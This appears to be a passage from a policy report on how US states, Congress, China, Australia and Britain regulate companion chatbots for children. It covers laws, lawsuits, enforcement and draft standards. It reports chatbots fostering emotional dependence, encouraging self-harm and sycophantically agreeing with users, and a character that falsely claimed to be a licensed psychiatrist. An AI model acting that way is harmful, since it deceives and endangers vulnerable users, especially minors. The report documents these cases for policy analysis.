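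Colorado may also bring the laws closer together by influencing how other states interpret them. On 11 August its attorney general proposed rules explaining what the state's law means by "reasonable measures", a phrase that other states use too. The draft lists factors such as whether effective safeguards were available, and how well the company tested and monitored its chatbot. No other state has comparable guidance, and Tobey and colleagues think courts and regulators elsewhere could come to rely on Colorado's.

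### What Congress and the president could do

Federal law could override (preempt) state laws and end the states' experiments before anyone has seen their results. State laws limiting local smoking rules similarly discouraged cities from adopting such rules.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order intended to curb state regulation of AI. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the order's effect depends on judges and Congress. The order also calls for a legislative proposal to preempt state AI laws, with an exception for child safety laws.

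Several bills in Congress deal with chatbots and children, and they would affect the states differently. Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with them. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). A nationwide ban would make many of the states' rules pointless even if it did not override them, since no company could lawfully offer a child the product those rules regulate.

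Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced a milder rival, the CHATBOT Act, the same month. It would require family accounts that let parents read their children's conversations and set time limits, but it would not require age verification. The Daily Signal reports that it would preempt conflicting state laws while letting states pass their own protections for children under 13. If courts find a conflict only when a company cannot obey both laws, most of the state laws would survive. If courts read "conflict" more broadly, states could lose their rules for teenagers, the age group whose deaths, including those of Sewell Setzer at 14 and Adam Raine at 16, prompted the state laws.

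The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed in June, would require risk assessments before release, annual independent child safety audits and alerts to parents when a child is in imminent danger. These requirements are close to the main duties in California's Adam's Law, which was then still a bill, and Schiff represents California. Congress may therefore also be borrowing ideas from the states. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the act without mentioning preemption. In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced another bill, which would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots from having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

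General AI bills could affect the state laws more than any of these. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says the freeze covers laws on AI development, and adds that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A freeze limited to development might spare a duty to show chatbot users a reminder but block a duty to stop a model from simulating romance, which may require its maker to train it differently.

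Federal politicians have also used child safety to bargain for preemption of state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported that the administration was offering to support federal online safety laws and age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws. In September, a draft by Senate negotiators combined a duty of care for AI companies with a clause overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Congress has not passed any of these proposals. The Senate overwhelmingly rejected an earlier attempt by Cruz to preempt state AI laws, but a bill that also offered parents child safety protections might do better.

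### No lawsuit yet against a chatbot law

Nobody appears to have asked a court to block a companion chatbot law so far, although companies have been quick to sue over related laws. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing among other things that it violated the First Amendment (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). The Justice Department has joined xAI's side, according to an anonymous tracker, *AI State Legislation* (2026), so the federal government may be willing to challenge other state AI laws. In July xAI also sued Minnesota over its ban on software that makes fake sexualised pictures of people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law* (2026).

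The closest case to the chatbot laws is one that NetChoice brought against New York on 13 November. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) objects to a law that makes websites display state-written warnings, arguing that the government cannot force companies to speak for it. A similar objection could apply to chatbot reminders, but they are easier to defend because a notice that a chatbot is not human states a plain fact, while a warning about harm makes a claim that companies may dispute.

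One reason for the lack of lawsuits is that nine of the twelve laws are not yet in force. Another may be that many of them are mild. An industry that helped shape or supported a law has less reason to sue over it. The 2026 laws in California and New York are more likely targets, because they regulate what chatbots say in much more detail and large companies opposed parts of them.

### States that sue without a chatbot law

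While legislatures were passing these laws, some attorneys general sued under much older ones. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, in the first state case over harm from a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) notes that a month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies, urging them to better protect users from sycophantic and delusional replies. By May, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) described the case as a template for other states.

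Pennsylvania sued the same company in May under its medical licensing law. According to the law firm Dechert, the complaint concerns a character called "Emilie" that claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a false licence number when asked. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June.

The largest group of cases followed on 14 October, when Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to seem agreeable and compassionate so that users would trust it, and that it misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI until companies can show that it is aligned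 with human values, which goes far beyond any chatbot law.

OpenAI replied that it already had protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate that version. The states say the new version is not clearly safer, and Common Sense Media has reported that some of its protections do not work as intended.

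Of the eleven states that sued Character.AI or OpenAI in these cases, only Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are among the twelve with a companion chatbot law, and their laws do not take effect until 2027. Arizona's attorney general sued months after the governor vetoed the state's chatbot bill. For these states, a lawsuit partly substitutes for a statute. A federal law aimed at state AI regulation might not affect these lawsuits, because they rest on general consumer protection law.

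The lawsuits also differ politically from the bills. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that every attorney general in the October group except Arizona's is a Republican, whereas 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta over social media. The states with chatbot laws are more politically mixed and include Idaho, Georgia, Oregon and New York.

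A settlement could still have effects well beyond the states that sued. In August 2026 Meta agreed to new child safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The terms bound only Meta, but it then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI is already asking the states for policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

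## China's rules on human-like AI services

China has one national rule for companion chatbots, while the United States has a dozen state laws. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. The Measures took effect on 15 July and add to China's existing rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI.

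China's rules apply to services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to offer the Chinese public "continuous emotional interaction", as translated in the newsletter Geopolitechs (*China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, 2026). Customer service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants, and educational and research services are exempt if they do not involve such interaction. A general assistant could therefore come under the rules if it also acts as a companion.

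Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, considers "continuous" the important word. Zhang told Nandu N Video's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), a report from a Guangzhou newspaper group, that a work tool would break the rules if it quietly acquired "emotional memory" and began to act as a companion. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, likewise told Science and Technology Daily that long-term memory and assigned personas produce a lasting emotional bond. New York's 2025 law also uses memory to define a companion, but it lists the behaviours that count, whereas the Measures do not say how long or how emotional a conversation has to be.

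### What companies must do

Companies may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and harm their real relationships. They also may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Both bans protect adults as well as children, whereas the lists of forbidden behaviour in California's and New York's 2026 laws are meant to protect minors. The same article also subjects companion chatbots to political censorship, banning content that contradicts "core socialist values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own.

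The strictest rule bars companies from offering anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or any similar intimate relationship. Companies need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. Companies must take effective measures to identify minors and switch them to a "minor mode" with time limits and regular reminders of the real world. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

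Users of any age must register and provide information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene and promptly notify the guardian or emergency contact. It must do the same if the user is suffering a major financial loss, so the rule also covers fraud. California's SB 243 requires only a referral to a crisis service. The Chinese rule could bring help faster, but it also means that a relative may learn what an adult has confided to a chatbot.

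Companies must remind users about the time after more than two hours of continuous use. In *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, the reminder recurs every two hours. When a user asks to leave, the company must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them.

Companies must also assess a service's safety when they launch it, add related functions or change it significantly through new technology, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers training data, responses to crises, protection of minors and elderly people, and complaints. Companies submit it to the provincial branch of the CAC, which reviews the reports every year and can inspect their premises. App stores must also check the paperwork. American courts have blocked California from requiring a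 comparable assessment under its children's design code, citing the First Amendment, a protection Chinese companies don't have.

The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a company refuses to comply or its violation is serious, they can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $15,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). If the violation harmed someone's life or health, the maximum is 200,000 yuan. For a company the size of ByteDance, which owns China's most popular chatbot, the regulators' power to close the service matters far more than these fines.

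### What changed after the draft

The CAC had published a draft for comment on 27 December 2025. The table compares it with the final text, using the translation of the draft in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any "emotional interaction" (Art. 2) | "Continuous" emotional interaction, with a list of exclusions (Art. 2) |
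| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent (Art. 12) | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other services to under-14s (Art. 14) |
| Talk of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation, and the company alerts a guardian or emergency contact (Art. 11) | The company intervenes and alerts a guardian or emergency contact (Art. 13) |
| Elderly users | No chatbots simulating their relatives (Art. 13) | Safety warnings and help with using the service (Art. 15) |
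| Training on conversations | Separate consent needed for all of them (Art. 15) | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information (Art. 16) |
| Pop-up notice that the chatbot is AI | At first use, at each new login and at signs of dependence (Art. 16) | At signs of dependence, besides a general duty to tell users (Art. 18) |
| After two hours | Reminder to stop using the service for a while (Art. 17) | Reminder to pay attention to the time (Art. 18) |
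| Deleting a child's chats | Guardians could demand it (Art. 14) | Only users have this option (Art. 16) |
| Audit of how companies handle minors' data | Every year (Art. 15) | As other national rules require (Art. 17) |
| Fines | None of its own (Art. 29) | Up to 200,000 yuan (Art. 30) |

Most of these changes made the rules easier for companies to follow, and several match objections outsiders had raised. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer and Sheehan (2026) pointed out that the draft's definition could cover nearly every public chatbot. They doubted that the CAC wanted this, because imposing such heavy duties on so many chatbots could damage China's position in AI. Adding the word "continuous" and the list of exclusions largely solved this problem.

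They also expected the CAC to soften the rule on training data. Chinese standards let companies train models on users' conversations unless the user opts out, and almost all companies do so. The draft would have required each user to opt in, but the final text requires that consent only for sensitive information. The change may help companion apps less than general assistants, because people tell companions a great deal about their health. Chinese privacy law counts health information as sensitive, along with all personal information about children under 14.

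The human takeover would have been expensive to staff and might have done harm. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who argued that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. Under the final text, the company is still expected to act but can decide how.

The draft would have banned a chatbot that talks to an elderly widow in the voice of her late husband. The final version drops this ban, and both versions encourage companionship services for the elderly. The government's 2025 "AI+" plan also calls for faster development of companion AI.

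The CAC became stricter about children's use, which worried it most. The draft would have let a 15-year-old have a virtual girlfriend if a parent agreed, but the final text bans this. The CAC reduced the number of services under the rules and the cost of running them, but the children's ban and the new fines mean that it did not simply give way to industry.

### Roots in China's gaming rules

Much of the text adapts China's existing rules on video games. Since 2021, China has let companies offer online games to minors only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Mobile internet providers must offer a minor mode that parents can switch on, and pupils may not use their phones at school. The spending limits, time limits and parental controls in the Measures follow the same approach, and Singer and Sheehan describe the rules as the first use of these anti-addiction tools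 on AI. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI mentioned addiction but gave no details.

Chinese officials also had domestic reasons for concern. A 2025 survey of over 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center found that more than 60% had used AI. Over a fifth preferred talking to AI and did not want to talk to other people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The children reported this preference themselves, and the finding cannot show whether chatbots caused it.

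### How much came from abroad

There is good evidence that events in the United States influenced the provisions on suicide, which gaming rules do not explain. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese policy discussions frequently cite the Character.AI case, in which a Florida teenager died, and that China had no incident as widely publicised. They say attention to the case led a Chinese standards body to list dependence on human-like AI among the risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025. The draft Measures followed three months later.

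Officials also knew about the foreign laws. Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote an official commentary accompanying the draft. According to Geopolitechs, Li mentioned the lawsuits against Character.AI, the Italian action against Replika, the new laws in California and New York, the EU's AI Act, and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry.

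Singer and Sheehan see several similarities between the Chinese draft and SB 243. Both require companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, remind them to take breaks and direct suicidal users to help. Singer and Sheehan write that the similarities "might not be a coincidence", because Chinese policymakers follow American regulation closely and often adapt parts of it.

This is strong evidence that the American cases helped put the subject on China's agenda, but much weaker evidence that Chinese drafters borrowed from SB 243. According to Geopolitechs's summary, Li's commentary cites the foreign laws to show that lawmakers elsewhere were also worried, but does not name any of them as a model, as California's legislature did when it took a definition from New York. Shared wording is the best sign of copying among American states, but it is hard to compare across two languages.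 The comparison therefore depends on unusual design choices, and the shared provisions are not unusual. Chinese drafters could have come up with all three without knowing about SB 243, and China already had rules on labelling AI content and long experience of limiting screen time.

The details also differ. China's reminder comes after two hours and California's after three. SB 243 relies on published protocols, annual reports and private lawsuits, which the Measures don't include, and it has no counterpart to China's rules on emergency contacts, safety assessments and virtual relatives. The timing doesn't show whether the Chinese drafters drew on California's bill either. The bill had been public since early 2025, so they could have read it, but China's standards body had identified the risk before Governor Newsom signed the law.

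Later Chinese rules may borrow more visibly from abroad. *我们还是理性人吗？* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, examines how the United States governs AI companions and where its approach falls short. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026), an article in a Chinese university journal, criticises the Measures for vague definitions and proposes improvements that draw on foreign experience. It recommends considering users' mental condition as well as age when identifying vulnerable people, and requiring risk testing in advance.

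### The missing technical standard

Chinese regulators often write a general rule and leave the details to a technical standard. The 2023 regulation on generative AI required companies to uphold core socialist values in what their models produced, but did not specify how to test for this. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, supplied the tests several months later. The rule on labelling AI-generated content and its technical standard came into force on the same day in September 2025.

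TC260 is drafting a mandatory standard for companion chatbots, *Basic Security Requirements for Anthropomorphic Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, with basic and enhanced levels of requirements. Members discussed it in Zhuhai at a meeting that ended a week before the government published the final Measures, and they now have to revise it substantially. The working group's leaders expect approval in April 2027, according to *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies. Approval would then come nine months after the Measures took effect.

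Singer and Sheehan expected the standard to settle what counts as emotional interaction. One detailed proposal came from Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and TC260 member, who would apply the rules when a chatbot meets two of three criteria:

1. It has an active ability to recognise the user's emotions.
2. What it recognises affects its replies.
3. It responds in a "structured empathetic style".

This test would apply to conversations in any product, and it could be very broad. A work assistant that noticed a user was upset and replied more gently would meet the first two criteria, even if the conversation was about a spreadsheet. Hong made the proposal before the final text added the word "continuous", and a standard based on the final version would presumably also need to measure how long the emotional exchange lasts. SESEC reports that the working group was still debating how finely to classify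 services, how to detect over-reliance and how users should be able to delete a chatbot's memories.

Until the standard is ready, companies have to guess when a chatbot is inducing addiction or when a user's distress requires intervention. Zhang told Nandu N Video that no quantitative criteria exist for either. A company will alarm relatives for no reason if it sets its threshold too low, and may miss a suicide if it sets it too high. In July an official at the China Electronics Standardization Institute was still calling for supporting standards, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). TC260 did publish draft security guidelines on AI and minors in June and took comments until 16 August, according to USITO's *TC260's Five National Standards for Public Comments* (2026).

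### Enforcement and withdrawal

The biggest changes came before the Measures took effect. Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao closed its AI agents, customised characters that users can create or choose, on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that theirs would close on 15 July, the day the rules came into force. Doubao called this a product adjustment and told users they could not retrieve their data after 15 October. It also directed them to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

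According to Zhang, these platforms had too many user-made agents to check whether each had become a companion, so closing the whole feature was safer. Tian Feng, who runs a technology research institute, told Nandu N Video that user-made characters would have exposed the platforms to unlimited responsibility for reviewing content. Task-based agents remain lawful, so both accounts suggest that a vague definition led companies to remove more than the rules required.

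Some users grieved for the AI companions they lost. China Newsweek's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) describes a woman whose boyfriend died in a road accident in June. She cloned his voice and gave an agent their shared memories. Four days after she finished it, she received the closure notice, and she said it felt like losing him again. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes another woman who cried for days over her AI boyfriend. The Measures require companies to give notice before they end a service, but they do not require a gradual wind-down, which the American consumer group Public Citizen recommends.

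Meanwhile, regulators had been using older powers against smaller apps. In late May, officials in Hangzhou had an app called EchoMe removed from stores after Nandu N Video's reporters found that it had sexualised characters and a youth mode that users could skip with one tap. It had not returned by 21 July. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service in May and came back with age checks. It now asks under-18s for a guardian's details and offers them only English practice or emotional guidance. In Shanghai, regulators had removed 14,000 agents by July, according to Tian.

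On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month campaign on protecting minors online. Nandu N Video reported that the campaign's targets include AI software that creates harmful personas and produces suggestive content, and that inspectors were also to check whether minor modes work. When the outlet's reporters returned to one of the apps after 15 July, it had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl.

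The known actions are removals, suspensions and orders to correct problems, and no company appears to have paid a fine under the Measures. In Italy's action against Replika, too, the order that cut off the service had a more immediate effect than the later fine. The lack of known fines also means the rules have so far worked mostly through companies' fear of what regulators might do.

### Whether the rules travel

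The Measures cover services offered to the public in China but do not mention foreign providers. Latham & Watkins concludes that they probably do not reach companies abroad, because the 2023 generative AI regulation expressly covers foreign providers and the Measures do not. Jia and Long (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the draft differently in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*. They noted that it did not limit providers to Chinese companies, so it could include services offered into China from abroad. The final text keeps the draft's wording about the public within China, so their argument still applies, but Latham's comparison is the stronger evidence of what the drafters intended.

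China's rules are unlikely to produce anything like the Brussels effect, because few foreign chatbot makers serve the Chinese market. The leading American chatbots are not officially available in mainland China. Chinese companies do not have to follow the rules abroad either, since the draft did not cover products aimed at overseas users, according to Geopolitechs. A Chinese company could therefore sell teenagers in Manila a virtual boyfriend that it withholds from teenagers in Shanghai.

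Another government could still copy the text. Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone* suggested that the draft might influence rules around the world when it appeared. Dong and Wang hope that better Chinese rules will offer other countries a "Chinese solution". No government appears to have named the Measures as a model yet. They are also awkward to copy whole, because the same text contains political censorship and the protections for users depend on a regulator with wide discretion.

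Individual provisions would be easier to copy, and Chinese rules could also spread through international standards. TC260 set up a group this spring to promote Chinese proposals for such standards, and TC260's AI security working group includes the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon and Siemens. A ban on virtual relatives like China's would be one of the clearest signs of Chinese influence on a foreign law. American legislators have concentrated on romance, sex and suicide, so a state that banned chatbots from playing a child's grandmother would probably have got the idea from China.

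## Australia and Britain extend online safety law to chatbots

Australia and Britain have extended their existing laws on social media and pornography sites to chatbots, whereas China wrote a new rule for companion chatbots. Australia and Britain each have an Online Safety Act, passed in 2021 and 2023 respectively, and a regulator to enforce it. Australia has binding rules in force, but Britain has so far only promised most of its chatbot measures. The two governments also watch each other closely, and Britain is now copying Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s. The spread of that ban shows how quickly governments adopt each other's child safety rules and whether they wait for evidence that the rules work.

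### Australia questions four companies

The Australian regulator, eSafety, started by asking for information, sending notices on 16 October 2025 to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, according to its *Responses to transparency notices*. The 2021 act lets eSafety make a company report on how it meets the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the government's list of what online services should do to protect users. eSafety can publish a summary of the answers. A company that does not reply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*, a note by the law firm MinterEllison.

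eSafety published its findings in March 2026. The table shows which company had which failing, as eSafety reported them.

| Failing | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robust age check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No referral to crisis support when users wrote about self-harm | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incomplete checks for unlawful or harmful content | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
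| No red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) across all AI models | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| No dedicated safety staff or moderators | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| No warning that asking for child abuse material is a crime, and no reports to the authorities | – | Yes | – | Yes |

To check ages, the companies mostly relied on app store ratings or on what users said about themselves at sign-up. The companies reported this themselves, but they had little reason to invent faults.

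Character.AI, which lawmakers in several countries knew from the Setzer case, had fewer failings on this list than its less famous rivals. A law written with the best-known company in mind may therefore miss the services with the weakest protections. California's new audits, for example, would probably cover none of the four, because smaller companies are exempt.

eSafety also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. Of these, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion, which eSafety takes to mean about 200,000 children nationally. In the American survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers said they had used one. The Australian sample included younger children, but that can hardly explain a ninefold gap, so the two surveys probably meant different things by "companion". The head of eSafety, Julie Inman Grant, said the line between the two kinds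 of chatbot was starting to blur, which makes any such count less reliable.

### Codes that the industry wrote

The technology industry drafts Australia's binding rules on chatbots. Under the Online Safety Act, industry members write codes of practice, which become enforceable when eSafety registers them. eSafety registers a code if it decides that the code gives the community appropriate safeguards. Australian law sets out industry's drafting role, whereas in the American states people argue about whether Google wrote parts of the chatbot bills.

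eSafety announced the chatbot rules in September 2025, when Inman Grant called chatbots that encourage suicide or hold sexually explicit conversations a "clear and present danger" to children (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots Are ‘Clear Danger’ to Kids, Australian Watchdog Says* (2025)). They took effect on 9 March 2026 as part of a set of nine codes, which also cover search engines, app stores, games and pornography sites. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* explains that the codes concern pornography, high-impact violence, and material that instructs people in self-harm, suicide or disordered eating.

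A chatbot that can generate such material without appropriate safeguards must check its users' ages. The codes do not prescribe a method or require government ID, and providers do not have to pass information about users to the government. Companion chatbots must also offer crisis and mental health information. The codes also put duties on other companies, so a second check may catch a child whom the first one misses. Some app stores, for example, must check ages before a user downloads an app rated 18+.

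The A$49.5 million penalty applies only if eSafety finds a breach and issues a direction, and the company ignores that direction. eSafety says it pursues systemic failures, not single incidents in which a child gets through. It named chatbots that can generate sexually explicit or other harmful material as one of its first three priorities for 2026.

eSafety does not appear to have fined any chatbot company under the codes so far. Most of the visible changes followed the earlier notices, after which one of the four companies withdrew from Australia and the others restricted access or promised better age checks. In June, three months after the codes took effect, the head of the child protection group ICMEC Australia still thought that sexual companion chatbots had "largely operated without meaningful scrutiny" until an investigation by the broadcaster ABC (Gannon (2026), in *Innovation without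 ethics*). That is hard on eSafety, which had published its own findings in March. But it suggests that the codes had not yet made much difference that an informed outsider could see.

### A duty of care and a clause on intimacy

The codes deal with content, so a chatbot that told a lonely 13-year-old it was her only real friend would not obviously break them. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, wanted to close this gap by extending the under-16 social media ban to chatbots. "Now is the chance to get ahead of the curve on AI," she said in *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia's under-16 social media ban* (2026). The government refused a blanket ban in June 2026, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, said existing laws already protected young people.

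On 27 October the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be "a huge wake up call" for parliament. The next day the House of Representatives passed a bill creating a digital duty of care, with an amendment by Chaney that the government had accepted. The amendment adds to the bill's list of harms any chatbot material or conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy" and encourages a child to depend on it "in place of human relationships". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes this wording from the Guardian.

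The clause applies only when both halves of the test are met, so it is much narrower than a ban on affectionate chatbots. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that children may still use chatbots. The second half may be difficult to prove. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot encouraged the child to rely on it instead of on other people, and a child who talks to a chatbot every night may have had few friends to begin with. China's ban on inducing emotional dependence raises the same problem of evidence, though the Chinese regulator has more freedom to act without such proof.

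Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House, and Chaney's clause appears to have survived. The act covers social media, games, apps and chatbots. According to Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026), companies must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and must assess the risks of their services in writing every year. The risk assessment duty resembles the one that American courts have blocked in California. People harmed by a company's breach of its duty can also take legal action against it, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026).

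To get the bill through the Senate, the government accepted a demand from the Greens, a small left-wing party, to raise the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. Five per cent exceeds A$109 million only for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion a year, so the change will matter far more to Google and Meta than to a companion app with a few dozen staff.

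ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the act "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if the opposition wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador, David Brat, objected that "vaguely defined" harms would push platforms to censor lawful speech and that the costs would fall mainly on American companies. Outside pressure can spread a rule, but Australia went ahead despite a foreign government's attempt to stop this one.

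The first provisions to take effect under the act, in December, raise the penalties for ignoring removal notices and let eSafety order the removal or blocking of services that make fake nude images of people, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

### The gap in Britain's act

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to three kinds of service: those on which users share things with each other, those that search the web, and those that publish pornography. Parliament wrote it with social media and search engines in mind, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on which of these the chatbot resembles. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the act if it meets three conditions together:

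1. People can interact only with the chatbot, and not with other users.
2. It does not search several websites or databases to answer them.
3. It cannot generate pornographic content.

The conditions produce odd results. An app that lets users publish characters they invent is probably inside the act, because users share content there. An app with one built-in friend, private conversations and no web search is outside it unless it can produce pornography, even if it is designed to make a child feel needed.

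The gap became a political problem when people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make fake nude images. Ofcom acknowledged that it lacked the powers to act against the tool, according to *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. In February 2026 the British government promised to "shut a legal loophole" and put every chatbot provider under the act's duties on illegal content. The promise soon drew attention in Australia, where writers at the University of Technology Sydney called Britain a useful example (UTS, 2026).

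Two laws that received royal assent at the end of April gave ministers the powers to keep that promise. The Crime and Policing Act added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. That section lets the government extend the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, to reduce the risk from illegal content or from the use of AI to commit serious offences. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act added section 214A, which lets ministers make online services keep out children under a given age or restrict particular features for them, for example with time limits or curfews.

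Stephenson Harwood points out that section 216A covers only illegal conduct. A chatbot that fosters dependence breaks no criminal law, so any rule against this would have to be made under the section 214A power concerning children, and would not protect adults.

Neither section puts a duty on any company until ministers write regulations, and both Houses of Parliament must approve those made under section 214A. This arrangement is fast and flexible, but it means Parliament agreed to regulate children's use of chatbots without knowing what the rules would be.

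### What ministers announced in June and July

The government set out the first of its plans on 15 June in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a progress statement to Parliament. Under-18s will not be able to use chatbots whose main purpose is to offer sexual relationships. General assistants such as ChatGPT will stay open to children, but users will have to prove they are over 18 to use features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

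Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that Britain would be the first country to ban sexualised chatbots for under-18s. This is doubtful, because China had already published its ban on virtual partners for minors and Australia's codes had applied to sexual chatbots since March.

In July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a second document, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (2026). In it, the government promised mandatory breaks for under-18s using chatbots, to reduce the risk of emotional attachment. It has not decided how long or how frequent the breaks will be, and will take advice from a panel of experts. If a break means the chatbot stops responding for a while, the rule will be stricter than those in most American states, where the chatbot only has to suggest a pause. Customer service and business chatbots will be exempt, and the regulations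 will set the other definitions.

In the July document, ministers also said they would work with health regulators on chatbots that give children harmful or unverified mental health advice, and would consider barring children from some services if other measures failed. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, can already act against chatbots that claim to diagnose or treat a mental illness. It has less power over chatbots that make no medical claims, even if a depressed teenager talks to one every evening.

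*AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), by the law firm CMS, collects objections to the June plan. Critics say that a ban on chatbots with a sexual or romantic purpose misses general companion apps, where users build their own characters and can become dependent on them. Teenagers may also move to worse products. After Character.AI barred minors in October 2025, smaller developers advertised replacements to them on social media, and these are generally much less safe.

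CMS also notes that the Department for Education has a stricter standard for AI products sold to schools. Under it, developers should not imply that a product has emotions, cultivate personal relationships with pupils, or use phrases such as "No one else will understand". This is close to the list of behaviours that New York now forbids. The British government could have used the standard as a starting point for chatbots that children use at home, but so far it has chosen breaks instead.

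### What the consultation can and cannot show

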